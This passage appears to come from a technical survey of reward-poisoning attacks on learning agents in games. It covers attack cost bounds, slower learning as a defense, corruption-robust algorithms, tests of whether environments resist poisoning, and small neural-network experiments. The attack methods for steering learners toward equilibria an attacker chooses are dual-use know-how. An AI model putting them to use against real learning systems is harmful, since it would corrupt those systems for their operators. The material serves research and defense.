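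Yao and colleagues prove that the attack works on any algorithm whose distance from the equilibrium shrinks at a polynomial rate, as long as the victim's reward function is smooth enough and the shift is not too large. If the root-mean-square distance shrinks like $t^{-\kappa}$, the total change to the victim's rewards is at most of order $T^{1-2\kappa/3}$. For the fastest possible rate, $\kappa=1/4$, the bound is of order $T^{5/6}$.

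This result is weaker than installing a chosen equilibrium, because the theorem guarantees only that play settles at least a certain distance from the original equilibrium. In Cournot competition, the guaranteed distance shrinks like $1/n$ as the number of firms grows. An attacker who also knows how all the players' rewards respond to one another can roughly choose the direction of the shift. In Cournot competition, it can set any direction by corrupting every firm's observations.

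The experiments used 10, 50 or 100 firms and a shift of 10. The firms' outputs approached the equilibrium without the attack, but under attack their distance from it leveled off above zero, and was smaller with more firms. The total change to rewards grew more slowly than the number of rounds. But with ten firms, the victim's false best response is slightly below zero, which is not an allowed output. By the formula above, the attacker would then have to keep changing the victim's reward by about 1 per round, and this steady addition to the total would be hard to see in runs of fewer than 20,000 rounds.

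### Slower learning as a defense

Faster algorithms are easier to disturb because the victim learns its false best response sooner, so the attacker's changes shrink faster. Yao and colleagues analyze a fast algorithm called MD-SCB and show that reducing its learning rate more quickly over time makes it more robust. The table compares the total change MD-SCB can tolerate from any attacker with the total that suffices for the single-victim attack.

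| Convergence rate $\kappa$ | MD-SCB tolerates anything below | The attack needs at most |
|---|---|---|
| **0.25** | $T^{0.75}$ | $T^{0.83}$ |
| **0.15** | $T^{0.85}$ | $T^{0.90}$ |
| **0.05** | $T^{0.95}$ | $T^{0.97}$ |

It is unknown which side in the two columns has the advantage. In the experiments, the attacker needed a smaller total change against faster learners.

Robustness slows learning. If the total change may be as large as $T^{0.8}$, the best learning rate makes the bound on the squared distance from equilibrium shrink like $T^{-0.13}$, compared with $T^{-0.5}$ for the fastest learning rate without an attack. Reducing the bound to a tenth then takes about 30 million times as many rounds, instead of 100 times as many. Choosing the learning rate also requires estimating the attacker's budget in advance.

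### What counts as corruption

*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) gives algorithms that adapt to the amount of corruption without needing it as an input. After every round, each player sees the expected reward of every action, including those it did not take. Corruption can mean that a player departs from the strategy its algorithm recommends, or that the expected rewards it sees are wrong. Let $C_i$ be twice the total of both kinds of corruption for player $i$ over all rounds.

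The algorithm predicts that the next round's rewards will resemble the last round's, and it lowers its learning rate when the rewards change a lot. In a two-player zero-sum game with $A$ actions each, player 1's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{(\ln A+C_1+C_2)\ln A}+C_1.$$

Without corruption, regret stays below a constant however long the game lasts. The opponent's corruption $C_2$ adds a term that grows only as $\sqrt{C_2}$, while the player's own corruption adds a linear term. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that a linear penalty for departing from one's own algorithm is unavoidable. For games with more than two players, they bound a stricter kind of regret, and play approaches a correlated equilibrium if total corruption grows more slowly than $T$.

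The bound does not protect players from the designs with low play cost described earlier, because Tsuchiya and colleagues also count false rewards for actions that nobody takes. Once both prisoners in the altered dilemma stay silent, the play cost is zero, but each prisoner still sees −2.5 instead of −1 for betrayal, so corruption grows by 1.5 per prisoner in every round. The bound then grows in proportion to $T$ and guarantees nothing. It is useful against an attacker who interferes only for a while or makes changes that fade.

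The players' goal also depends on whether the altered rewards are real. If a faulty channel misreports the rewards, players want low regret under the original ones. If the designer actually gives players the new rewards, they benefit from learning the altered game quickly, which a robust algorithm helps them do.

*Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (2026) proves bounds with the same pattern, growing linearly with a player's own corruption and with the square root of the opponent's deviations. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) shows that players using online mirror descent, a standard no-regret method, still converge to the set of Nash equilibria if their total departure from the algorithm is finite. This convergence result is a counterpart to Zhang and colleagues' theorem that a fixed budget cannot guarantee steering, but it covers only particular algorithms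 and a particular class of games.

### Environments that resist poisoning

Some environments are hard to attack even when the learner takes no precautions. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an exact test for a single learner whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The test uses a convex program to search for rewards that make the target policy better than every alternative in the states the target visits, without changing the target's own rewards. If no such rewards exist, any successful attack has a cost proportional to $T$. For example, no reward that is linear in the dose of a drug can make a medium dose strictly better than both a low and a high one. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also applied the test to linear approximations of three simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run. Learners adopted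 the attacker's policy in 97% to 100% of the cases labeled vulnerable, and failed to adopt it in 88% to 93% of those labeled robust. The labels apply to the approximations, and the same task could receive either label in different training runs.

No equally general test appears to have been published for games with several learners, but the results above partly show what could make such games resistant. Ma and colleagues can install any pure target in a one-shot game with an unrestricted payoff table, at a cost that grows more slowly than $T$, so resistance has to come from other conditions. A fixed reward range can provide it in a game with several periods, as in Liu and Lai's example. Learners that fit a restricted model, such as the linear one above, might also provide it. However, Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker who acts through one agent could lower its cost by exploiting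 the other agents' conflicting goals.

*Robust equilibria in continuous games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies a related property, that an equilibrium stays exactly where it is under any sufficiently small change to the payoffs. It shows that such equilibria are also stable under a common family of learning rules, even with random disturbances. The Cournot equilibrium above lacks this property, since a slight change in one firm's costs changes every firm's output. Mutual betrayal in the original dilemma has the equivalent property for a finite game. Each prisoner loses 1 by deviating, so mutual betrayal remains an equilibrium if every payoff changes by less than 0.5. The property protects an existing equilibrium against small changes but doesn't stop a designer who can make large ones.

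### Tests with neural networks

Few studies test reward poisoning on groups of neural-network learners. *Poisoning the Well* (2023) considers attacks on a whole group of deep reinforcement learning agents. *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Choi, Cho and Lee, 2025), a short conference report, uses a team of simulated crawling robots learning to walk. The attacker places a cube in the arena that gives every robot a reward of 100 when one of them touches it. The reward for walking is at most 1 per step, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1.

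The robots abandoned walking and rushed to the cube. Choi and colleagues show that a single contact can mislead a team whose members share rewards. But the false reward was about a hundred times larger than the real ones, so we can infer little from the experiment about small reward changes. The researchers also didn't test whether an attacker can make a chosen joint policy the only equilibrium.

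Huang and colleagues' grid version of the stag hunt comes closer because payments led two neural networks to a chosen outcome. However, that outcome was already an equilibrium. None of these experiments used language-model agents or a deployed system. Wu and colleagues' papers on recorded data don't even include tests with simpler learners.
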